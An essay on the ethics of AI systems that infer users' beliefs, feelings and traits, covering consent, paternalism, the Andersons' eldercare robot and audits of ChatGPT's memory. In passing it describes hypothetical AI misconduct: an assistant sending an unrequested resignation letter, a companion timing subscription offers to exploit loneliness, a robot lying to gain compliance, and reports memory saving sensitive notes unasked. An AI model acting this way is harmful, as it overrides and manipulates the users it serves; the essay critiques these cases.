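# The ethics of AI that models its users' minds: inference, consent and autonomy

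## What it means for an AI to model a user's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants, feels or intends from what they say and do. Psychologists first studied it in people and other primates. Researchers now also study it in social artificial intelligence (AI), meaning assistants, companion chatbots, care robots and other AI systems that interact with people and adapt to them. These systems routinely draw conclusions about their users' minds as they answer them, which researchers call mental-state inference. The ethical questions are when a system may do this, what a user's consent allows, and what respect for the user's own judgment requires of the system after it has done so.

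Suppose a woman asks an assistant on a Saturday evening to cut a lasagne recipe down to one portion. She mentions that she moved to the city in spring, asks what is on nearby that week, and discusses a television series until after midnight. She never says she is lonely, but the assistant infers it. Its next reply is warmer and ends with the address of a board-game café.

The example is invented, but Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, recorded a real reaction close to it. They ran a tool over the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed each user what a language model could conclude from the conversations. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she had not expected a system to reach it from what she had typed.

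Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, divides such episodes into elicitation, attribution and use. Elicitation covers the evidence and the conditions that produced it, including the recipe, the late hour, and any question the assistant asked to find out whether she would be eating alone. Attribution is the output, which may be a label ("probably lonely"), a score, a note, or just an adjustment that makes the next reply warmer. The system treats it as true of her whether or not it is. Use is whatever happens next. Here it was a café tip, but the same attribution could be used to time an advertisement, passed to a relative, or stored for a later conversation in a system such as ChatGPT's memory. The division matters because permission at one stage does not make up for a fault at an earlier one. Horiuchi argues that if the assistant drew the evidence out of her under a pretext,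 her later agreement to the use does not excuse the pretext.

### States, traits, beliefs and intentions

A user may be lonely for one Saturday or for several years, and the evidence for each is quite different. Anger at a cancelled train is a passing state, and a record of it is out of date by the next morning. Neuroticism is a lasting trait, a tendency to feel worry and distress readily across many situations, and one angry message is very weak evidence of it.

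A belief is what a person thinks is true, and it can be false. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a service robot whose user wrongly thinks the cup is in the drawer. To help, the robot has to track where the cup is separately from where the user thinks it is. An intention is what a person has decided to do. Picking up the cup looks the same whether the person intends to drink from it or hand it to a guest. A person can also want something without intending to act on it. The woman with the lasagne, for example, may want company but have decided to stay in.

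The same behaviour can fit many states of mind. A man who stops going to his usual café may believe that it has closed, or may have gone off coffee. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem with simulated pedestrians, because researchers can set their beliefs and desires and check a model's answers against them. Records of real behaviour don't include the beliefs and desires behind it. The best check available is to ask the user what she feels, though people misjudge themselves too.

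### How accurate the inferences are

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must predict where Sally will look. Language models now do very well on simple versions. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 put about 100% probability on where the character would look rather than on the object's true location. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) notes near-perfect scores on several older test sets.

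These scores measure something narrower than they seem to. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two open models and found components that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. In the model they examined most closely, the same components respond to Sally's outdated belief, to a photograph of a scene that has since changed, and to a copied variable in computer code. When the researchers took an internal signal from the photograph stories and added it while the model read belief stories, the answers shifted about as much as they did with a signal from the belief stories. The success is still real, since noticing that a record is out of date is a large part of following a false belief, and the researchers leave room for further machinery specific to beliefs. But the puzzle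 supplies every fact the solver needs, which a user's messages rarely do. Skill at one test also doesn't carry over to the next. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models that process images two tests, one about what another person can see and one about intentions in moving triangles. No model resembled typical adults on both.

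The results are worse with real people. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 American teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The teenagers donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, predicted their answers from the relevant month of messages. The models did well on hostility and exclusion by peers, putting 73% to 90% of the teenagers in the correct one of four score bands, depending on how the researchers prepared the messages. On support from friends, they put 16% to 29% in the correct band, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

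Yet the predicted support scores were, on average, about 70% "close" to the true ones. For example, if five teenagers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale and a model predicts 3 for everyone, its average error is 1.2 points out of a possible 4. That makes it 70% close, even though its predictions don't show which teenagers feel unsupported. Ding and colleagues found much the same pattern. Predictions bunched together, and for support, belonging and three other measures, they had almost no relation, or a slightly negative one, to the reported scores.

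The models also tended to treat a kind message as proof that its recipient felt supported, though it proves only that someone offered support. For privacy reasons, the study used only models that could run inside a secure system. Stronger models might search the messages better, but they would still lack evidence of how a message felt to the person who received it.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test on eleven stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored them against emotions that people had tagged turn by turn in their own conversations. The best model scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with partial credit for near misses. All eleven models did worse with participants who had a mental-health diagnosis. Only eleven people took part, and some labels overlap ("nervous", "jittery"), so the exact scores deserve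 little weight. The gap for people with a diagnosis is more worrying, if it holds up in a larger group, because a misreading could do them more harm.

Models infer personality traits somewhat better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between personality scores that a model drew from a guided conversation and scores from a standard questionnaire. Squaring these correlations shows that the two methods share between 14% and 34% of their variation. Participants nonetheless rated both as equally accurate, giving each four out of five, which suggests that a user's agreement with a model's inference is weak evidence that the inference is correct.

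Models also tend to infer too much about users. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems reconstruct ten people from their real conversations with a companion chatbot. The systems recovered much of what the people had revealed but also added things they had not. To illustrate, the paper describes a companion that has one wrong line in its notes and congratulates a user on a job the user was unsure about.

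Even if a system is accurate on average, its inference about a particular user may be unreliable. Suppose that one user in ten is lonely, and that a system correctly classifies 90% of lonely users and 90% of the others. Among a thousand users, it will flag 90 who are lonely and 90 who are not. A flagged user therefore has only an even chance of being lonely, although the system is 90% accurate overall.

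### What consent requires

Consent is valid when a person is able to decide, understands what she is agreeing to, gives permission voluntarily for a specific use, and is free to withdraw it. Inference makes the understanding condition the hardest to meet, because a user doesn't know what can be inferred from what she discloses. Monteiro and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave. From that request, a model can plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

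People are poor at predicting what a language model can infer from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts and asked which of eight personal attributes a model could infer from each. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. When they rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. The attributes were demographic, such as occupation and place of birth, so the study did not test whether people can foresee inferences about moods or traits, which are unlikely to be easier to predict. The participants also knew that the study was about privacy and were looking for leaks, which few people do when they use an AI for everyday tasks.

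It seems that a user can consent to a kind of inference, for a stated purpose, without foreseeing each conclusion, much as a patient consents to a blood test without knowing the result. But she must know that the inference is taking place and what it is for. The purpose matters a good deal to users. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the AI platform's own use of an inference at 3.75 out of 5 on average, against 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. General consent to personalisation, in which a system changes what it says or does according to what it holds about the user, would not distinguish between these uses, though the participants plainly did.

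The remaining conditions for consent are also hard to meet. If a firm requires its employees to use the assistant, their consent means little. Acute distress can weaken a user's ability to decide, yet it is one of the states a system might most usefully detect. Consent is also hard to withdraw, because a user may delete a conversation while the system keeps the conclusion it drew, or delete the conclusion but leave the messages from which the system can draw it again.

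### Autonomy and paternalism

Consent protects autonomy, a person's capacity to form their own judgments and values and to act on them. On one account, which owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people are autonomous when they can reflect on their motives and endorse them. Suppose a woman wants to keep chatting with an assistant at midnight but may not want to be someone who acts on that wish. An assistant that detects the wish and encourages it, without giving her a chance to consider whether she endorses it, weakens her autonomy in this sense. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes a similar conflict in a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge their existing biases.

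On relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers did most to develop, other people sustain or damage a person's capacity for autonomy. Friends who take a user's word about her own feelings, and sometimes argue with her, help to maintain that capacity. A companion chatbot that treats its label for her feelings as better evidence than her denial teaches her to distrust herself. Relational accounts can conflict with those based on reflective endorsement, because she might reflect and sincerely endorse her evenings with the chatbot while losing the friendships she needs to reflect well. But pressing that point comes close to telling her how to live.

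Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. It is soft when the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, and hard when it is neither. John Stuart Mill's example of the soft kind is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, whom a bystander may seize if there is no time to warn him, because he has no wish to fall into the river. Stopping a man who knows the danger and means to cross regardless is hard paternalism, which needs a much stronger defence. (Refusing to help a user hurt somebody else is neither, since it protects another person.)

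Suppose the woman asks the assistant to send a message quitting her choir. If she wrongly believes that rehearsals have moved to a night when she works, holding the message back long enough to tell her is soft paternalism. It would be hard paternalism to hold it back because she seems lonely, when she has the facts and is tired of singing. Mental-state inference makes this distinction easy to blur, because a system that attributes distress to her can classify any interference as soft on the ground that her choice comes from the distress. If the attribution is wrong, the interference is actually hard paternalism.

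### Harm through error and harm through accuracy

Horiuchi bases a legal test on the distinction between harm that comes from relying on a wrong attribution of a mental state and harm that a correct attribution makes possible. In Street's example of the first kind, a user complains about a boss, and an assistant that can send email mistakes the frustration for a wish to resign and sends a resignation letter. The user wanted the boss to clarify a new project, so an assistant that understood this would not have sent the letter.

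Suppose the woman with the lasagne really is lonely, and a companion service works out that Sunday evenings are her worst. It chooses that time to offer her the expensive subscription, in a message about how much it has missed her. This is manipulation, because it influences her by exploiting a weakness in her reasoning instead of offering her reasons. It works because the service is right about her loneliness. If it had picked the wrong evening, she could have dismissed the offer. The more accurate its inferences are, the better it can time its offers. Protecting her would require a limit on what the service may do with the knowledge, or on whether it may seek the knowledge at all.

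An accurate inference can also trouble people before anyone exploits it. Of the 215 inferences that Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate and uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Most of the others caused no distress, and curiosity was the more common reaction. A more accurate model might have avoided the 22 inaccurate inferences, but it would still have made the 15 accurate ones and might well have made more like them.

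## An eldercare robot that decides when to accept a refusal

An 82-year-old man who lives alone has a robot that brings him his tablets. At eight in the evening it offers him a blood thinner, which lowers his risk of a stroke, and he says, "No, not tonight." The robot can accept the refusal, remind him again later or notify his carer. If it accepts, he may be harmed by a decision he never meant to make, but if it notifies the carer, it may be reporting an adult for making his own decision.

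The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson were the first to build machines for this kind of decision. They work in machine ethics, which tries to give machines ethical principles to act on. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wrote that one reason for the work was to prevent harm by increasingly autonomous machines. Their program MedEthEx (2006) advised health workers whose patients had refused a treatment. EthEl, described in Anderson and Anderson's *ETHEL* (2008), applied the same principle to medication reminders for older people. A health worker could ignore MedEthEx's advice, but EthEl itself issued the reminder or contacted the person overseeing the patient's care.

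### Duties, scores and a learned rule

The method starts from the British philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds a person unless another duty outweighs it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is binding, but the duty to help an injured cyclist on the way outweighs it. The Andersons took three such duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). They left out the book's fourth principle, justice, which concerns how to share care and its burdens among patients.

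Ross offered no procedure for cases where duties conflict, and the Andersons wanted a machine to find one. They scored each action on each duty, from +2 (strongly satisfied) to −2 (severely violated). In MedEthEx, a competent adult patient had refused treatment, and the health worker could accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again counted as only a minimal violation of autonomy, because nobody proposed to force the treatment on the patient.

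The program compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from the scores of the other, duty by duty. The Andersons had it learn which differences favour which action through inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule consistent with every example. They gave the program four cases with the right answer, and the same four with the answer reversed as examples of what to avoid. It began with a rule under which any action beat any other, and narrowed it until the rule fitted all eight examples. The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists generally agree with them.

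The program learned the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A fully autonomous decision is intentional, well enough informed, and free enough from both outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear. The lower threshold for harm fits Ross's view that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them.

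The scoring allowed only 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the answer ethicists favoured in the 14 that weren't used to derive it. This is a modest result, since an ethicist could write out all 18 answers by hand. But the Andersons believed nobody had stated this rule before, and it is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute. They later built a more general version of the method, GenEth, and ethicists agreed with its judgments on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. All these tests measure agreement with ethicists, so they can't show whether the ethicists are right.

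### Working the refusal through

In EthEl, notifying the overseer replaces trying again. A doctor, or whoever else oversees the patient, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the most good the dose could do and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. EthEl uses these figures to calculate how the likely harm and lost benefit increase over time. If the harm takes twelve hours to develop, EthEl doesn't need to call anyone soon after a missed dose. It can remind the patient later, and it notifies the overseer only if the patient disregards the reminders and the likely harm or lost benefit reaches a critical level.

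Suppose that the stakes have reached that level by the next morning. The man still refuses, because he wrongly believes that he has already taken the tablet. These scores are invented, but they follow the Andersons' scale:

| Duty | Notify the carer | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoiding harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Doing good | +1 | −1 | +2 |

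Accepting his refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because the refusal is based on a mistake. With scores like these, under the learned rule, the robot should notify the carer when the difference is at least −2 for autonomy and either at least +1 for harm or at least +3 for benefit. Here the difference is −2 for autonomy and +2 for harm, so it should notify the carer.

Now suppose he knows he hasn't taken it. The drug bruises his arms, he has talked it over with his doctor, and he would rather run the risk. Accepting now scores +2 for autonomy, the difference falls to −3, and the robot should accept. It should still accept if the harm is as severe as the scale permits. The difference for harm then rises to +4, but the rule permits only soft paternalism, not hard, so the robot may not challenge a fully autonomous refusal.

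### The score that nobody measures

The two versions of the case differ by one point in the autonomy score, and that point depends entirely on what the man believes and why he is refusing. MedEthEx got this information by asking the health worker questions and turning the answers into scores. The doctor enters figures into EthEl for harm, benefit and timing, but none for why the patient refuses.

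A social AI alone with the man would have to infer it, perhaps from the words "not tonight", his tone of voice and how often he refused last week. If the tablet is still in the dispenser, the robot can tell him so, and if he then takes it, nobody needs to score his autonomy. A fear of medication or a low mood is much harder to detect. In the tests described earlier, language models often failed to work out from people's messages how they felt, so there is little reason to trust a robot's first impression.

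Even a good inference is uncertain, and the learned rule has no way to represent that uncertainty. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the man is mistaken. If it treats him as mistaken and scores his refusal as less than fully autonomous, it will be wrong in four out of ten such cases, and each time it will report a man who had made a decision he was entitled to make. If it treats him as not mistaken, it will leave the other six uncorrected. Somebody, perhaps an engineer adjusting the number of false alarms, has to choose how confident the robot must be before it reports a refusal, and that choice will affect patients as much as anything in the rule.

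The errors may also affect some people more than others. In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) review decades of criticism of theory-of-mind research and argue that robotics should abandon the concept. Psychologists based much of that research on the claim that autistic people lack the ability to infer others' states of mind, and some have since said the same of deaf people, Indigenous peoples and the poor. The evidence on autism suggests instead that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble reading each other. Elmadagli and Renoux want researchers to ask, among other questions, whether an apparent inability is really disinterest, resistance or an exercise of agency.

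The question applies to the man with the tablet. Someone who ignores three reminders may be confused, or may be sick of the robot. If its designers took their idea of a normal reply from a narrow group of people, the robot is more likely to mistake annoyance for confusion in anyone outside that group. This is a prediction from the critique, which is a literature review and not a trial of robots. Dropping the term "theory of mind" would not remove the problem, though. Elmadagli and Renoux themselves accept that a robot needs to keep track of false beliefs to work with people.

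The robot could ask him why he is refusing, which is probably the best thing to do but carries a risk. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* points out that chatbots invite people to disclose things and perform care in ways that can support or undermine their autonomy. If the robot asks in a hurt voice and the man takes the tablet to please it, his decision to take it is less his own than his refusal was.

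### A utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist

The Andersons' rule combines several moral traditions, and these come apart when each has to deal with the refusal alone.

A utilitarian judges an action by its effects on the well-being of everyone involved. Suppose the robot's own reminders have failed, and calling the carer would reduce well-being by 3 units, counting her interrupted evening, the man's annoyance and the chance that he unplugs the robot and loses every later reminder. Suppose also that a visit persuades him nine times in ten if he is mistaken, but only one time in ten if he has made up his mind. If one missed dose reduces his well-being by 2 units on average, a visit gains at most 1.8, so the robot shouldn't call. After a week of missed doses, the expected loss might be 20. A visit then gains 18 if he is mistaken and 2 if he has made up his mind, so the robot should call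 only if he is mistaken. If the expected loss is 100, it should call in both cases.

Unlike the learned rule, this calculation can use the robot's uncertainty directly. If the robot is 60% sure, after that week, that he is mistaken, the expected gain from a visit is 11.6, well above the loss it would cause. But his reasons matter only because they predict what a visit would achieve, and once the danger is great enough, the calculation supports hard paternalism. Mill, himself a utilitarian, argued against such paternalism on the grounds that adults usually know their own interests better than others do, so a society that leaves their informed choices alone will do better in the long run. A utilitarian who accepts this may end up close to the Andersons' rule, but would have to give it up if leaving those choices alone turned out not to be better in the long run.

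For a Kantian, the man is someone who sets his own ends, and nobody may treat him merely as a means to good health statistics or even to his own longer life. Immanuel Kant thought that people have duties to look after themselves, but not that others may force them to fulfil those duties. So if the man has weighed the bruises against the stroke and decided, the robot should accept his refusal, however bad the odds. If he thinks he has already taken the tablet, the robot should tell him the truth, because this lets him make the decision he meant to make. The Kantian would also object if the robot secretly analysed the man's voice to find out whether his "no" counts, because this would subject him to a test he had no chance to refuse.

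A care ethicist would probably find the choice between accepting and notifying too narrow. Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto helped to develop care ethics, which starts from the relationships in which people depend on one another and focuses on what a particular person needs from those around him. The man may be refusing because his carer used to bring the tablet herself and stay for tea, and stopped coming when the robot arrived. If so, the learned rule doesn't meet his need whatever the autonomy score, because accepting leaves him alone and notifying may bring a worried carer who checks the dispenser and leaves. The care ethicist would want the carer to visit without being prompted by an alarm. The weakness of this approach is that close attention to someone's needs can turn into constant monitoring, and care ethics has no formula for when to stop.

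All three would correct a simple mistake about whether he had taken the tablet. They disagree most when the refusal is considered and dangerous. The utilitarian may then call the carer against his wishes, which the Kantian will not do. The care ethicist will look for a way to keep people close to him without taking the decision from him, perhaps by asking whether he would like his daughter to know. The three can also reject the same action for different reasons. Suppose the robot could get him to take the tablet by pretending that his daughter had rung to insist on it. The Kantian rejects this because it is a lie, and the care ethicist because it uses his bond with his daughter to manage him. The utilitarian rejects it only if he is likely to find out, or if such lies would damage trust in care robots generally.

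The Andersons' rule matches the Kantian position on considered refusals. This result depends on the cases they chose to learn from, and a utilitarian who answered the same 18 cases differently would have obtained a different rule by the same method.

### Asking the patient instead of the ethicist

The Andersons expected their approach to hold up because they applied it to how machines should treat people. In presenting a later eldercare robot, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argued that people are more likely to agree on that question than on how human beings should treat one another.

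But older people's wishes may well differ on this point. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, asks how often and how obtrusively a robot should check on someone who is not moving. Someone afraid of falling may welcome the interruption, while someone who prizes independence may find it maddening. Misselhorn objects that the Andersons relied on ethical experts, because it is doubtful that ethics has experts as other disciplines do and because the people affected could speak for themselves. The Andersons' three duties also leave out values that matter in care, including dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data the robot collects, and the learned rule applies to every patient alike.

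Misselhorn proposes a robot that learns its user's values within a fixed framework. Researchers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. They would then write scenarios in which values such as health and privacy conflict. During a training period, the robot would present these scenarios to its user, record the choices and build a profile of how the user ranks the values. It would keep adjusting the profile as the user commented on its decisions. If the man with the tablet ranked independence far above safety, his robot would intervene less.

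This is a clear improvement in one respect, because the robot asks him what he values before it has to act on a guess. But the profile is also a model of his mind, and it lasts longer than a guess about a single evening. The profile indicates how much weight to give his decisions, but the autonomy score depends on whether "not tonight" is a decision at all, and the profile can't show that. A man can rank independence first and still be wrong about whether he took his tablet.

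People who have come to expect too little face a further danger. Misselhorn mentions old people who feel useless to society and don't believe they deserve treatment. Philosophers call the wishes of such people adaptive preferences, because they have been fitted to bad circumstances. Misselhorn proposes discussing the problem with older people in interviews and focus groups, rather than letting experts overrule them. That may work while researchers are drawing up the list of values, but it helps less months later, when a depressed man tells his robot not to bother about him and the robot lowers the weight it gives to his health.

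Another design, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, would have the robot weigh a person's character, the quality of the action and its likely consequences, then use a formal logic of obligation to work out what is required, allowed or forbidden. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, in Bioethics Today, describes the model as using data about the user to estimate the consequences. The model could produce a verdict on the refusal, but somebody would have to set the weights, and the robot would still have to find out what the man meant by it.

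### Principles for assistants and for machines that emulate empathy

Two frameworks from 2024 deal with systems much more like today's social AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, considers assistants that plan and act for a user in line with the user's expectations. It treats value alignment as involving four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. It considers an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense.

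MedEthEx and EthEl can't detect this kind of failure because they score only what happens to the patient. Suppose the company behind the man's robot fears being sued and sets it to notify the carer after every refusal. The company is then protecting itself at his expense, even if it calls the setting a safety feature. An analysis of all four parties reveals this conflict. It also includes the carer, whose evenings the company is using up, and other patients who may need her more.

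However, the report does not settle whether the robot should accept the man's refusal or notify someone. It lists both autonomy and care among the values of a good relationship between a user and an assistant, and here they conflict. Appealing to the user's expectations doesn't help much either, because the man may have expected a robot that reminds him, while his daughter, who paid for it, expected one that would ring her. The framework is more useful for excluding options, as it gives good grounds for rejecting a robot that makes him feel guilty or one that reports him to protect its maker from a lawsuit.

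The other framework is IEEE 7014-2024, the engineering body IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. It gives guidance on developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. According to IEEE's working group, it covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. That would include a robot that listened for confusion in the man's voice, but probably not EthEl, because it worked from a doctor's figures and a clock.

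The standard is therefore relevant to the gap in the Andersons' method. In IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, written while the standard was a draft, the group's chair, Ben Bland, described work on meaningful consent and on limits to the use of intimate data. He also held that the makers of such systems must explain how and why they select emotional data, build models of people's feelings and act on those models. For the robot, this would mean telling the man beforehand that it listens for signs of confusion and may call his carer if it hears them. He could then object to the listening before it affected how the robot treated a refusal.

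The standard's stated purpose could support either accepting the man's refusal or challenging it. IEEE wants such systems to maximise human flourishing and to protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation. Taking the tablet may help the man to flourish, but so may making the final decision about what he swallows. The drafters knew that the choice of moral theory mattered. Bland listed utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and human rights as possible starting points, and wrote that all of them had drawbacks.

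IEEE (2026) comes closer to giving practical instructions. It extends the 2024 standard to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants and other partners. Its 29 recommendations include advice not to overstate what a system understands, according to a summary in Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. A robot that followed this advice would tell the carer that the man had refused twice without giving a reason, rather than that he was confused.

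Andrew McStay, who chaired the group behind the follow-up, includes steering distressed users towards human help among the remedies in *Intimate Functionality* (2026). This suggests an option that EthEl lacked, in which the robot offers to put the man through to his carer and he can decline. That would suit a refusal that comes from loneliness or worry, but it would do little for a man who is sure he has taken his tablet and sees nothing to discuss. McStay also concedes that a standard has little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement rules or compliance guidance. Until then, the robot's maker can choose whether to follow it.

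## ChatGPT's memory of how its users think and feel

ChatGPT can write down its guesses about a user and use them months later, whereas the eldercare robot has to act on its guess about a person within minutes. OpenAI introduced this memory in 2024 so that users would not have to explain themselves again in every conversation. The notes may record a user's job or diet, as well as what the user wants, fears and believes.

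Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users recruited through the survey site Prolific. The users obtained their histories under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. These 80 users are among 300 donors whose 825,000 exchanges Karnam, Weber and Gummadi (2026) analysed in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Over time, those donors disclosed more personal data, of more kinds, and more often treated ChatGPT as a companion, so ChatGPT has more to make notes from.

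Dash and colleagues searched users' histories for the traces ChatGPT leaves when it saves a note. They found notes for 65 of the 80 people and looked at the message just before each one. Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% of the notes without a detected request, though the true share may be a little lower because a keyword search will miss some requests. In a larger audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found signs of a request behind just 0.6% of 12,112 notes from 766 users, although a language model did the labelling and Garimella calls the work a first pass.

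### Sorting the notes by state of mind

Dash and colleagues sorted the notes using seven theory-of-mind categories that psychologists had drawn up from tests for young children. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked every category that fitted a note, then checked its answers and dropped any that the note's wording did not support. It found at least one category in 52% of the notes. The percentages below are shares of those notes, and they add up to more than 100% because one note can fit several categories.

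| Category | Share | What one such note recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | He strongly wants to change his life |
| Intentions | 16% | The user means to work on self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | The user feels lonely at times |
| Beliefs | 11% | The user relies on ChatGPT's advice, with little access to doctors |
| Knowledge | 7% | The user had not heard of a Gantt chart |
| Percepts (how things seem to the person) | 7% | Marijuana helps the user slow down |
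| Non-literal speech | 2% | The user's hair looks like a basket of bananas |

The 52% figure makes the notes sound more intimate than they are, because GPT-4o was instructed to count anything a person prefers as a desire. A preference for short answers would count toward the figure, as would a fear of failure. Garimella judged that about 65% of notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Emotions are a better guide to how much ChatGPT records about feelings. They appear in about 7% of all the notes Dash and colleagues collected, or roughly 150.

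Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the sorting. They agreed with each other 96% of the time on average, and with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Such figures overstate how reliably the rare categories are labelled. Non-literal speech appears in about 1% of all notes, so an annotator who never used that label would still agree with a careful one about 99% of the time.

The labels for personal data are less reliable. GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of the notes, and in 7% it found the kinds that the GDPR specially protects, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. On a sample of 100 notes, the two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74%. The 28% is probably also too low under the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That would include even a note about formatting if it is stored in a named account.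 More significantly, 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unless the user asked.

### Whether the notes match what users said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are grounded in what the user had said. The figure measures the share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes ChatGPT's own earlier notes. This word overlap is a weak test, since a message reading "my sister is depressed" contains two of the three words in the false note "User is depressed". A note that repeats an earlier false one will also score well. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

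They also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Some ratings were too low because the judge could not see a file the user had uploaded. Participants with any notes had about 32 each, so if the ratings are roughly right, about three notes per person had little or no support.

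A note can also match a user's words and still be false. Someone who types "I'm useless at my job" after a bad meeting may be good at it, and may realize that by the next morning. Dash and colleagues worked only from the histories, so they can't say whether the notes were true of the users, or whether the users knew about them or minded. They also didn't measure how the notes changed later answers. The sample was small, nearly three-quarters male, and almost entirely from Europe and the United States.

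### How the memory has changed

The study describes a design that OpenAI has since largely replaced. In the original version, ChatGPT wrote each note during a conversation, and users could see the notes in a list. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a second method, in which a background process reviews many past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT has stored about the user. OpenAI introduced this method in April 2025 and greatly expanded it in June 2026. If someone mentions a trip to Singapore in July, the memory changes to the past tense once July is over. Users now get a summary that they can correct, and they can go back to the old list.

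This fixes a problem with old notes, which went stale. A record of a bad week in March should not affect the answers a person gets in October. But it also makes conclusions harder to trace. Dash and colleagues could match each note to one message, whereas a conclusion drawn from forty chats has no single message behind it and may be something the user never said.

OpenAI's stated rules on sensitive material have loosened. In January 2026, Dash and colleagues recorded OpenAI's statement that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that sensitive information users share can appear in memory, and advises those who don't want this to use a temporary chat. OpenAI still gives the older assurance on another help page.

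In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memory can help select the ads when a user has personalised ads switched on. Advertisers do not see the chats or memories. At first, OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

### Can a conclusion wrong someone by itself?

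Suppose ChatGPT infers that a man is lonely and saves a note saying so. It never mentions the note or uses it in an answer, nobody at OpenAI reads it, and the system deletes it a year later. Some philosophers would say that the man may have been wronged even though he suffered no identifiable harm.

One argument for this treats privacy as control over how important information about us flows. Bumbăcea's *Is mind-reading an intrusion?* gives the example of a judge who lawfully obtains a list of someone's phone calls as evidence. If she uses the times and lengths of the calls to work out things about his private life that have no bearing on the case, she breaches his privacy. The man with the lonely evenings likewise gave ChatGPT his messages to get answers. On this view, if ChatGPT draws a conclusion about him that it didn't need for those answers, it breaches his privacy as the judge does.

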